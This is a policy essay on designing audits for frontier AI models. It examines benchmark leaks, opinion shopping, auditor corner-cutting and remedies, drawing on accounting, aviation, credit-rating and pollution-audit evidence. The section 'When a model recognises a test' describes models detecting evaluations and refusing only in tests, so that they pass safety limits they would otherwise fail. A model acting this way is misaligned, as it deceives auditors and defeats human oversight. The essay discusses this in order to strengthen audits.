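OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks. An audit standard that followed OpenAI's advice would have adopted two unreliable tests, one after the other.

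Both tests measure coding ability, where a leak makes a model look more capable than it is. On a safety test, a leak can make a model look safer than it is, for example because the model has learned to refuse the published dangerous requests. Faulty scoring can also hide danger. Suppose a model can complete 22% of a set of hacking tasks, but the scoring rejects correct solutions on a sixth of the tasks. The model will score about 18% and pass under a 20% limit.

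Keeping the questions secret helps prevent leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty ones. One answer is to have several independent reviewers check the questions in private and to replace the questions regularly.

### When a model recognises a test

A model can also recognise a test it has never seen. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were tests. Given one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

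Newer models have made the problem more pressing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had often seen Claude Opus 4.6 say that it was being tested. Apollo did not expect to learn much about whether the model was well behaved without substantial further experiments. Transluce's finding that models are slightly more cautious with AI company staff suggests that the user's identity can matter too.

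A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, but even a small difference in behaviour can change the verdict. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 4% of ordinary conversations about hacking, but recognises 70% of the test conversations and always refuses in those. If it behaves as usual in the other 30%, the auditor measures a rate of 1.2%, and the model passes a 2% limit. Running more of the same tests would make the auditor more confident in this rate without correcting it.

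A fixed checklist probably makes it easier for a model to distinguish tests from real use, because the wording and format stay the same from one audit to the next. Auditors can reduce the problem by basing tests on real use and comparing the results with records of the model's behaviour after release.

### Audits as rituals

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals that give comfort without much evidence. Power was writing about Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors often could not judge the work itself, such as the quality of a lesson, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for monitoring it. Organisations responded by producing the records that auditors wanted.

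Power describes two ways audits can go wrong. An organisation may give audits to a separate office that produces paperwork while everyone else works as before. Or the audit may change the work itself, as when teachers spend time documenting lessons instead of preparing them. When an audit misses a scandal, people often demand more audits, so failure does not necessarily make ritual audits less common.

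The argument applies to an AI developer that can show an auditor an excellent risk committee, with minutes, even though its model is dangerous. It also explains why removing the checklist may not be enough. A 2009 inquiry found that the safety case for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft, a structured argument that it was safe to fly, had itself become a paperwork exercise. But Power interprets how audits developed and does not measure how often they fail, so a drafter cannot use the book to decide whether a particular check is worth keeping.

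### What checklists do well

Some checklists prevent harm. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied a 19-item list in eight hospitals around the world. Staff confirmed details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient had received antibiotics. After the hospitals adopted the list, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the rate of major complications from 11% to 7%. The study compared the same hospitals before and after, so other improvements could explain part of the change.

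Results were much weaker when Ontario told its hospitals to use surgical safety checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted the lists. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be chance. The hospitals had reported very high use of the list, but in an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested that many staff had not really used it. If he was right, staff were ticking the boxes without doing the checks.

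Pilots began using checklists in the 1930s, after the crew of a prototype Boeing bomber took off with its controls locked and crashed. A checklist works well for this kind of error because the danger is known and the right action is the same on every flight, but the crew still has to use it. In 1987, the crew of Northwest Airlines Flight 255 skipped the checklist that would have reminded them to set the wing flaps, and 156 people died.

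Surgeons and pilots use checklists to remember steps, usually minutes before a mistake would matter. A developer's audit happens less often, and the developer benefits from passing whether or not the danger is gone. Checklists therefore suit parts of an AI audit where the possible errors are well known and the right answer doesn't change, such as confirming that two people approved access to the model's weights, but they are much less suited to finding new ways to misuse a model.

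### Signs an outsider can look for

Outsiders can't watch the audit, but published reports often contain clues. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers including JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports that appeared to share results. This may be innocent, since the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Readers should ask how much of the data came from the company named on the report.

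A long run of audits without a failure is also grounds for suspicion. If one audit in ten should fail, the chance that 30 in a row pass is about 4%. One auditor of New York hiring tools gave "passed" verdicts, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which a tool had failed. Companies may have fixed problems beforehand or kept bad reports private. An outsider can distinguish these explanations from weak auditing by asking how many audits ended without a published report and what each company changed because of its audit.

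Findings that concern only paperwork, such as a missing signature or an out-of-date policy, suggest that the auditor never examined the danger. So does a report that cites a management certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence of how a model behaves. Readers can check whether any finding required the auditor to run the model or interview someone. Missing paperwork can also be a bad sign. Local Law 144 requires employers to disclose when they first used a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86% of audits, which suggests that few people were checking the reports.

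Readers should also compare an audit's conclusion with the work done to reach it. One hiring software company wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public report left out the number of candidates in each group.

When an audit was done matters as much as what it concluded. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. If a report on the June model sets no such conditions, the developer may still have it on its website after giving the model new tools.

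Finally, an outsider can count how many of the past year's public incidents the listed tests could have caught. A low count alone is weak evidence that the list is out of date, because a good list prevents the incidents it covers. The evidence is stronger if several incidents involve the same unlisted danger and the next edition still leaves it out.

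## How developers can shop for a favourable opinion, and what limits it

A developer can prepare for the checks on a fixed checklist, but under a loose standard it can instead look for an auditor who already thinks it has done enough. Suppose the standard for the June release says only that safeguards against hacking must be "adequate". Three competent auditors examine the safeguards carefully and honestly, and two find them inadequate. If the developer can choose which opinion to publish, it can publish the favourable one and the public will not see the other two.

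Opinion shopping can therefore happen without a corrupt auditor, as long as auditors disagree and the company can choose among them. Auditors disagree more when the standard is vaguely worded and when few people understand the subject well.

### What a developer can choose

A developer can choose the scope of an audit as well as the auditor. For example, it can have the auditor examine the public chatbot and leave out a coding tool that runs on the same model. It can also choose the criteria, and a management certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to earn than a pass on a test of the model's behaviour. If the developer's own safety framework supplies the criteria, it can sometimes rewrite the framework.

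The developer can also time the audit for the month after it fixes a known fault, or end the contract when an unfavourable conclusion looks likely. Finally, it can decide which results to publish, as some New York employers did when they paid for bias audits and kept the reports private.

Brundage and colleagues found that developers can already do much of this. When developers give outsiders non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

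### What each extra opinion is worth

Suppose auditors score a developer's safeguards out of 100, with 70 as the pass mark, and the developer deserves a 60. The auditors make honest errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of their scores fall between 50 and 70. Any one auditor has a 16% chance of passing this developer. The chance that three auditors all fail it is 84% × 84% × 84%, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one will pass it.

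| Auditors the developer can choose from | Chance of a pass, errors of 10 points | Errors of 5 points | Errors of 10 points, partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% | 32% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 41% |

Halving the disagreement reduces the gain from shopping among five auditors from 42 percentage points to 9. A more precise standard can do this, but auditors who follow the same narrow checklist may agree only because they all overlook the same danger.

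The first two columns of results assume that the auditors' errors are independent. In the last column, the errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they might if the auditors relied on some of the same tests. If all the auditors made exactly the same error, consulting more of them would not help the developer.

The calculation also assumes that the developer can learn each auditor's verdict before choosing and can hide the failures. Few developers would pay for five full audits, so they would rely on preliminary conversations, which predict the verdict less well. The table therefore shows the most that shopping could achieve with that many auditors. A developer that can also vary the scope and date has more chances. With three auditors, two scopes and two dates, it could choose among twelve audits, although their results would be far from independent.

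Shopping also makes a pass less informative. Suppose half the developers deserve a score of 60 and the other half deserve 80. If each sees one auditor, 16% of the passes go to developers that should have failed. If each publishes the best of three opinions, the share rises to 29%, and with the best of five it is 37%. Developers that deserve to pass also gain, because they can get another opinion if the first auditor scores them too low.

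### What happened when companies changed auditors

Researchers cannot observe the opinion a company would have received from an auditor it didn't use. Early American studies compared the last opinion from the old auditor with the first from the new one. They found no general improvement and concluded that shopping did not work. But they left out companies that kept a lenient auditor, which is also a way to shop.

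Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, tried to estimate the opinions British companies would have received if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. The method uses a company's finances and previous audit report to predict its chance of an unfavourable report if it keeps its auditor and if it changes. For example, the chance might be 30% with the current auditor and 20% with a new one. If companies tend to make the choice with the lower chance, their behaviour is consistent with opinion-shopping. Lennox found that the companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite choices.

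*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) later applied the method to American companies between 1996 and 1998. The sample included 828 auditor dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. Lennox attributed 142 of the dismissals (17%) to opinion shopping. On average, changing auditor lowered the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion by 18 percentage points in those cases and raised it by about 1.7 points in the others. The average improvement across all 828 dismissals was therefore less than two points, which helps explain why earlier researchers missed the opinion shopping.

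The 17% is uncertain because Lennox counted a dismissal as shopping whenever the model predicted a better chance of a favourable opinion from a new auditor. The figure therefore includes companies that changed auditors for another reason and happened to benefit. But other evidence points to shopping. These dismissals came an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the rest, and companies know more about their auditor's likely opinion later in the year. Audit committees approved 38% of the suspected shopping dismissals, compared with 65% of the others.

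*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) applied the same approach to opinions about internal controls, the checks that companies use to keep errors out of their accounts. An auditor who finds a flaw in these controls must decide whether it is a "material weakness", which requires an unfavourable opinion, or only a "significant deficiency", which does not. Competent auditors can disagree about this. The sample covered 11,361 yearly records from clients of the four largest audit firms between 2005 and 2011, including 322 in which the client dismissed its auditor.

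Companies again tended to choose the option with the better predicted opinion. The pattern was stronger where several audit firms competed closely in the same city, and among the 85 dismissals in the second half of the year. It was weaker when a client moved between two of the four largest firms, which suggests that smaller firms were more often lenient.

Newton and colleagues found no sign that companies in the same years shopped for opinions on whether they could stay in business. They suggest that outsiders can often see financial trouble coming but may learn of a control weakness only from the auditor's report, so a company gains more by keeping a control weakness out of the report. A frontier AI audit is like a control audit in this respect, because outsiders have few other ways to learn what the auditor found.

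More AI auditors would shorten the wait for an audit, but the finding on competition suggests they would also make opinion shopping easier, because each developer would have more opinions to choose from. Investors' mood may matter too. The American Accounting Association's *Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping* finds that shopping for internal-control opinions is more common when investors are optimistic, and investors are often optimistic about fast-growing industries.

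### Credit ratings and complicated products

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and sold slices of the bundles to investors. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated the slices, and the banks paid for the ratings. In slides for *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2008) quote a former chief of Moody's, who explained that banks paid only if they got the rating they wanted, and could otherwise adjust the product or try another agency.

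Skreta and Veldkamp argue that inflated ratings became a serious problem because the products being rated had become more complicated. Banks had paid for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone doesn't explain why the problem came so much later. Agencies' ratings differ more for a complicated product than for a simple one, which gives the seller more reason to shop around and publish only the best rating. The published ratings are then too high on average even if every agency is unbiased, and adding more agencies makes the problem worse.

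Some evidence from the crisis fits this account. Slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as we would expect if sellers had hidden worse opinions. But most slices had ratings from two or three agencies, which left sellers less room to hide an unfavourable one.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that slices given the top rating, AAA, by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices with only one of those ratings. Agreement between two agencies should indicate a safer slice, and investors paid extra for it. Shopping alone cannot explain the higher default rate. The agencies also raised ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. This fits "catering", in which an agency changes its opinion to please a client.

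A drafter has to deal with both shopping and catering, which need different remedies. Making a developer publish every opinion it receives would expose shopping but do little about catering, because all the opinions might be favourable. Reducing catering requires changing how auditors are paid and what happens when they are wrong.

### Testing many models and publishing one

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by popular vote. Users type a request and pick the better of two answers from unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to launching its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 private models on the site between January and March 2025.

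Even identical models can get different scores, because each score depends on a sample of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

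LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. It put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would fade as new votes came in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the 100-point gain in one version of the simulation depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed.

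Both sides have a point. The two copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores give no reason to think one is better, but a company can still publish the higher score. Each margin was roughly 22 points, and with that much noise the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high. More votes reduce the noise, so the organisers' lower figure is plausible for a model with thousands of votes.

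The organisers also distinguish between choosing a better model and choosing one that scored well by luck. They argue that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is right as long as the company releases that model. Willison (2025) reproduced the organisers' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. The organisers then added the version that Meta had made available for download to the leaderboard.

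Luck can affect safety tests in the same way. Suppose the limit is 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and a developer has five versions of a model that would each complete 22% on average. If the test has a standard error of two percentage points, each version has a 16% chance of scoring below the limit, and there is a 58% chance that at least one does. If the auditor then retests the chosen version on new tasks, it again has only a 16% chance of scoring below the limit, so the developer would get through both tests about 9% of the time.

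The five versions would probably make many of the same mistakes, so 58% is too high. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions could give a company as much advantage as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. The equivalent number depends on how closely the versions' scores are correlated, which outsiders can't measure without seeing the unpublished versions. For one family of models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions but 0.46 when they used the average score that decides the ranking.

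Scoring the chosen version on new tests corrects for lucky results, even if nobody knows how many versions the company tried. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with systems of equal true ability, where reporting the best result inflated the score by 1.5 percentage points after 3 tries and by 4.0 points after 50. Choosing the winner on one part of the data and scoring it on another removed nearly all of the inflation.

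The leaderboard, since renamed Arena, now uses a similar remedy. It still lets companies test several versions privately, but it labels a released model's score preliminary until enough new votes arrive (Arena, 2026). A company that lists a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Once testing of a public model begins, the company cannot stop it.

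Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once. New votes correct the published score, but readers still cannot see how many attempts a company needed. Willison thought the leaderboard's first reply had avoided this issue, and that the hidden scores would help people judge how well each company builds models. Similar records would help an auditor judge how reliably a developer builds safe models, since one that needed 27 attempts to build a safe model may struggle to do it again.

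### Good reasons to change auditor

Many companies change auditors for ordinary reasons. Of the 828 American dismissals that Lennox studied, 163 had a stated reason, most commonly lower fees (55 cases). A company may also want more expertise. Newton and colleagues cite research showing that companies with unfavourable opinions on their internal controls were more likely to dismiss their auditors and to choose higher-quality replacements.

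Sometimes a more favourable opinion is also more accurate. Smith School of Business' *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes a study of companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2015. After moving, they received more favourable opinions on whether they could stay in business. The researchers examined whether companies were moving to get a favourable opinion from a compromised auditor, but concluded that they were mostly moving to larger offices with more relevant expertise. To test the opinions, the researchers checked whether each company went bankrupt within a year. AI auditing has no such test yet, because a developer with weak safeguards may go years without a catastrophe.

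A new auditor also knows less about the company. Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that British managers changed auditors to avoid unfavourable reports, but also that the change itself made reports less accurate. Forcing companies to change auditors at regular intervals could therefore do harm. It could also hide shopping. When the US audit regulator considered compulsory changes in 2011, a former chief executive of the audit firm Deloitte warned that a company could pass off a change it wanted as one the rules required. The regulator dropped the idea in 2013.

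Auditors can also be wrong. In the earlier example, a developer that deserves an 80 still has a 16% chance of failing with a single auditor. If the standard never allowed a second opinion, a developer that wrongly failed would have no way to correct the result.

### What the remedies can stop

Under the American disclosure rules that Lennox describes, a listed company must promptly report a change of auditor, along with any disagreements with the old auditor and any unfavourable opinions from the previous two years. Share prices tend to fall when a notice reveals a disagreement, so the rule makes shopping more expensive. But the 142 dismissals that Lennox attributed to shopping took place under these rules, and four-fifths of all notices gave no reason for the change. The evidence doesn't show how much shopping there would have been without disclosure.

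The American rules also don't require a company to report a move between two offices of the same audit firm, though one of the researchers behind the office study thinks they should. An AI standard could require developers to report any change of firm, office or lead auditor. It should also require them to report auditors they consulted but never hired, because a company that asks five firms for an informal view and hires one would have no change of auditor to report.

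The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 goes further. The maker of a higher-risk product, such as a hip implant, needs a certificate before selling it and chooses which certifier (a "notified body") to apply to. The maker may not apply to two certifiers at once for the same assessment. It must declare any earlier application that it withdrew before a decision or that another certifier refused. If a maker withdraws its application, the certifier must tell the other certifiers.

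The declarations matter more than the ban on parallel applications. With only the ban, a maker could try three certifiers one after another and have the same 40% chance as before, though it would take longer. A certifier that knows about an earlier refusal can ask what went wrong and look there first. There is little public evidence on how much shopping these rules prevent. Applications are confidential, and a shortage of certifiers has made shopping harder anyway.

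Standard contract terms can limit a developer's choices after it hires an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want common terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for outside AI assessments, is an early attempt to write such terms. A contract could fix the scope, criteria and dates before the work starts, and require the developer to publish the conclusion whatever it is. It could also let the auditor say publicly if the developer ended the contract early, and why. These terms are too new in AI for anyone to know how well they work, and they don't stop a developer from consulting several auditors before signing.

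Publishing every opinion would make extra auditors useful to the public. In the earlier example, a developer that deserves a 60 has a 58% chance of passing if it gets five independent opinions and publishes only the best. If all five auditors publish their scores and the average decides the result, the chance falls to about 1%. Five audits would be expensive, but a developer that disputes a result could pay for two more and accept the majority verdict of the three. The chance that a majority of three would pass the developer in the example is 7%.

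The most direct remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. Skreta and Veldkamp found that having investors order the ratings would reduce the bias but might make the market for ratings collapse. A regulator could instead assign auditors from a list of qualified firms, which researchers tested with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator may have to choose the individual auditor as well as the firm. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish companies shopped between firms but not between partners in the same firm, whereas an earlier study in China had found shopping between partners too.

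A regulator that assigns auditors can still let a developer object on reasonable grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise. Suppose the regulator names three auditors, lets the developer reject one and picks at random from the other two. Even if the developer knew in advance how each would rule, its chance of an undeserved pass would rise only from 16% to 24%, compared with 40% if it could choose any of the three. Assignment would not reduce the 16%, which comes from the auditors' own errors.

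## How auditors cut corners, and what makes them do the work

When a regulator assigns the auditor, the developer cannot pick a lenient one. But the auditor can still save money by doing very little work, and its conclusion alone may not reveal this.

### When skipping the work pays

Suppose an auditor has agreed to examine the June release for a fixed fee. Thorough work would cost the auditor $800,000, while token work, such as reading the developer's summary and signing, would cost $200,000. If someone later proved that the auditor didn't do its job, the fines, damages and lost clients would cost it $5 million.

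An auditor saves $600,000 by doing only token work and loses $5 million if it is caught. If it cares only about money, it will therefore cut corners unless the chance of getting caught is above 12% ($600,000 divided by $5 million).

An auditor who does token work is penalized only if someone reviews the audit, notices how thin it is and proves that the standard required more. Suppose an inspector reviews 20% of audits and catches 90% of the token work in them, so a token audit has an 18% chance of being noticed. If the standard tells the auditor to re-run 50 safety tests and the audit file contains none, the inspector can prove the failure almost every time, say 95%. The overall chance of a penalty is then about 17%, and thorough work is cheaper for the auditor.

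If the standard requires only "whatever work the conclusion needs", the auditor can reply that it judged the summary to be enough. If the inspector wins a third of these disputes, the chance of a penalty falls to 6% and the expected penalty to $300,000, half of what the auditor saves. To raise the expected penalty to match those savings, the regulator would have to review 40% of audits, double the penalty or win twice as many disputes.

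In the earlier model of audit hours, a moderately vague standard made auditors do extra work to be safe. That model assumed the inspector's reading of the standard always prevailed. An auditor that can dispute that reading and often win has much less reason to be cautious.

Fear of losing the client makes corner-cutting more attractive. Suppose thorough work has a 30% chance of turning up something that would cost the auditor future contracts worth $1 million in profit. Token work then saves the auditor another $300,000 on average, and the chance of getting caught has to exceed 18% to deter it.

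### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in western India. In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and air, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

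The rules were strict on paper, but the regulator considered the audit reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have taken all the readings.

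For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system during 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random from the certified firms that had volunteered. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Half of these "back-checks" took place within ten days of the auditor's visit. The colleges audited a different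 class of plant, so they never competed with the auditors they were checking.

In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the trial, the checkers also visited a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. The legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of these plants, but the checkers found readings in that range at only 19%. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the checkers found 59% over it.

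Invented readings clustered just under the limit because a figure there showed compliance without attracting attention. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the checkers did, so the false figures hid good performance as well as bad. They may have done this because writing down a narrow pass took less work than sampling properly and documenting a very clean plant.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

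Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firms reported more violations at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the improvement cannot have come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

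The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Those plants also faced the greatest risk of a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit. More truthful audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour mainly where a bad result led to a serious penalty.

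### Why nobody can say which reform worked

Every plant under the new system had an assigned auditor, pooled pay and back-checks, and the accuracy bonus began for all of them in the same year. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some changes would probably have failed alone. An auditor that nobody checks can take a higher fee without doing better work. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts business, even with back-checks. And an assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of sampling still has a reason to make up the results.

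Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling gradually as the plants cleaned up, but it jumped when the accuracy bonus began, while other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improved accuracy. Audit firms that had recently had one at a plant under the old system then reported more accurately at such plants.

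The bonus was too small to be the only reason auditors did the work. Travelling to a plant and taking the readings cost about 26,000 rupees, while the gap between the highest and lowest pay was 17,500. An auditor that skipped the work and received the lowest pay would still have been 8,500 rupees better off. Auditors probably also feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificate.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at a tentative $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. An important difference from AI is that a checker in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant with the same equipment as the auditor, whereas two AI auditors may disagree about what to measure.

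### Faked work under detailed rules

A precise standard makes skipped work easier to prove, but an auditor can respond by faking the records. BF Borgers was an audit firm in Colorado with hundreds of clients. American standards required it to hold planning meetings, document its work and have a second reviewer approve each audit before it issued a report.

In May 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, banned the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, from auditing companies the SEC oversees. According to the SEC's summary of its order (2024), the firm's staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new work. The papers recorded planning meetings and reviews that never happened. The order covered filings by 369 clients between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least 75% of those filings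 relied on work that fell short of the standards.

According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*, one employee entered the electronic approvals of the staff auditor, the lead partner and the second reviewer within seconds of each other. BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

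Inspectors had known for years that the firm's audits were poor. Hamilton & Associates Law Group reports that inspectors found deficiencies in all seven audits they reviewed in 2017, eight of nine in 2019 and all eleven in 2022. Between 2019 and the 2021 inspection, the firm grew from 80 listed clients to 168. One partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year, which leaves less than two working days for each.

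So the chance that an inspector would find bad work was close to 100%, far above the 12% in the earlier example, but for years no penalty was large enough to stop the firm. A delayed penalty also deters less. If an auditor discounts future money at about 10% a year, a $5 million penalty seven years away counts as about $2.6 million today. The chance of paying it would have to exceed 23%, instead of 12%, to make thorough work worthwhile.

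The detailed rules eventually helped, because a missing second reviewer is much easier to prove than poor judgement. They would have helped sooner if poor inspection results had automatically restricted the firm, for example by barring it from taking new clients until it passed. Canada's audit regulator did not impose such a ban until December 2023.

Inspectors also need the original electronic files, because a printed approval looks the same no matter who entered it. With the files, they can check when each person signed and how much of the text matches last year's audit. An AI auditor could likewise copy test results from an earlier model, so its records should identify the exact version it tested and include the model's raw answers.

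### Consulting fees and borrowed evidence

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen stood to lose both fees if it upset Enron. But the audit fee alone was a good reason to keep Enron happy, so these figures don't prove that the consulting caused the audit to fail.

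The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services auditors can sell to companies they audit, and put listed companies' auditors under a new oversight body. As Duflo and colleagues note, Congress did not require companies to change auditors periodically, although three former heads of the SEC had testified in favour. Companies still chose and paid their auditors, so the law reduced the money at stake but did not remove the conflict of interest.

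Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits, including those for SOC 2 reports, which cover a company's security controls. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's claims that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. The whistleblower, deepdelver, also alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company generated the auditors' conclusions for them.

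Delve denies this, saying that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. Its founders, Kaushik and Kocalar, replied that policy templates are standard on every compliance platform. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to the student newspaper The Tech (2026), but that is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the claims remain allegations.

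Even by Delve's own account, customers edit a draft report before the auditors test the controls and issue the final version. This can be harmless, because a company usually writes the description of its own systems in a SOC 2 report, but it would be a serious problem if the draft already contained the auditor's conclusions. An AI audit standard can let a developer or its software supplier organise the evidence, but require the auditor to write the conclusions itself, after the testing, and to keep dated drafts.

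### What the remedies cost

Some remedies raise the chance or size of a penalty for cutting corners, while others reduce what the auditor gains by pleasing the client.

| Remedy | Main cost | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Back-checks of some results | A small part of the cost of each audit | Part of the successful Gujarat package, with tentative evidence of a separate effect |
| Re-performance of a whole audit | About as much as the first audit | The Gujarat trial repeated individual readings, not whole audits |
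| Signed opinions | Almost nothing | BF Borgers faked the approvals inside its files |
| Liability | Insurance, legal fees and possibly fewer auditors | The risk of ruin did not save Andersen's audit of Enron |
| Limits on consulting | Lost income and expertise | American law has had them since 2002, but other reforms began at the same time |
| Payment from a pool | A levy and a body to run it | Part of the Gujarat package, paid for with money raised for the study |

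A small back-check can catch an auditor that invents results. If an auditor reports 50 test results, 30% of them false, and a second team repeats five chosen at random, the team has about an 85% chance of picking at least one false result. As long as a false result leads to a penalty, checking a few results in every audit can therefore put the chance of being penalized well above 12% with little extra work.

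But a back-check repeats only what the auditor reported. If the auditor never examined the tools that let the model act on outside computers, all 50 results could be accurate and the audit would still be poor. Re-performance can find such gaps because the second auditor starts from the criteria and chooses its own tests. If re-performance exposes token work 95% of the time, repeating one audit in seven gives an auditor who does token work a 13.6% chance of getting caught. At $800,000 each, the repeats add about $114,000 to the average cost of an audit. A standard could combine a small back-check in every audit with full re-performance of a few.

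When the lead auditor signs the audit opinion, one person is answerable for it, and the firm cannot easily blame a junior employee. The signature has little effect unless someone might later compare the opinion with the work. The standard could have the lead auditor sign a statement of what they personally reviewed and how many hours they spent, so that an inspector can check the statement against the records.

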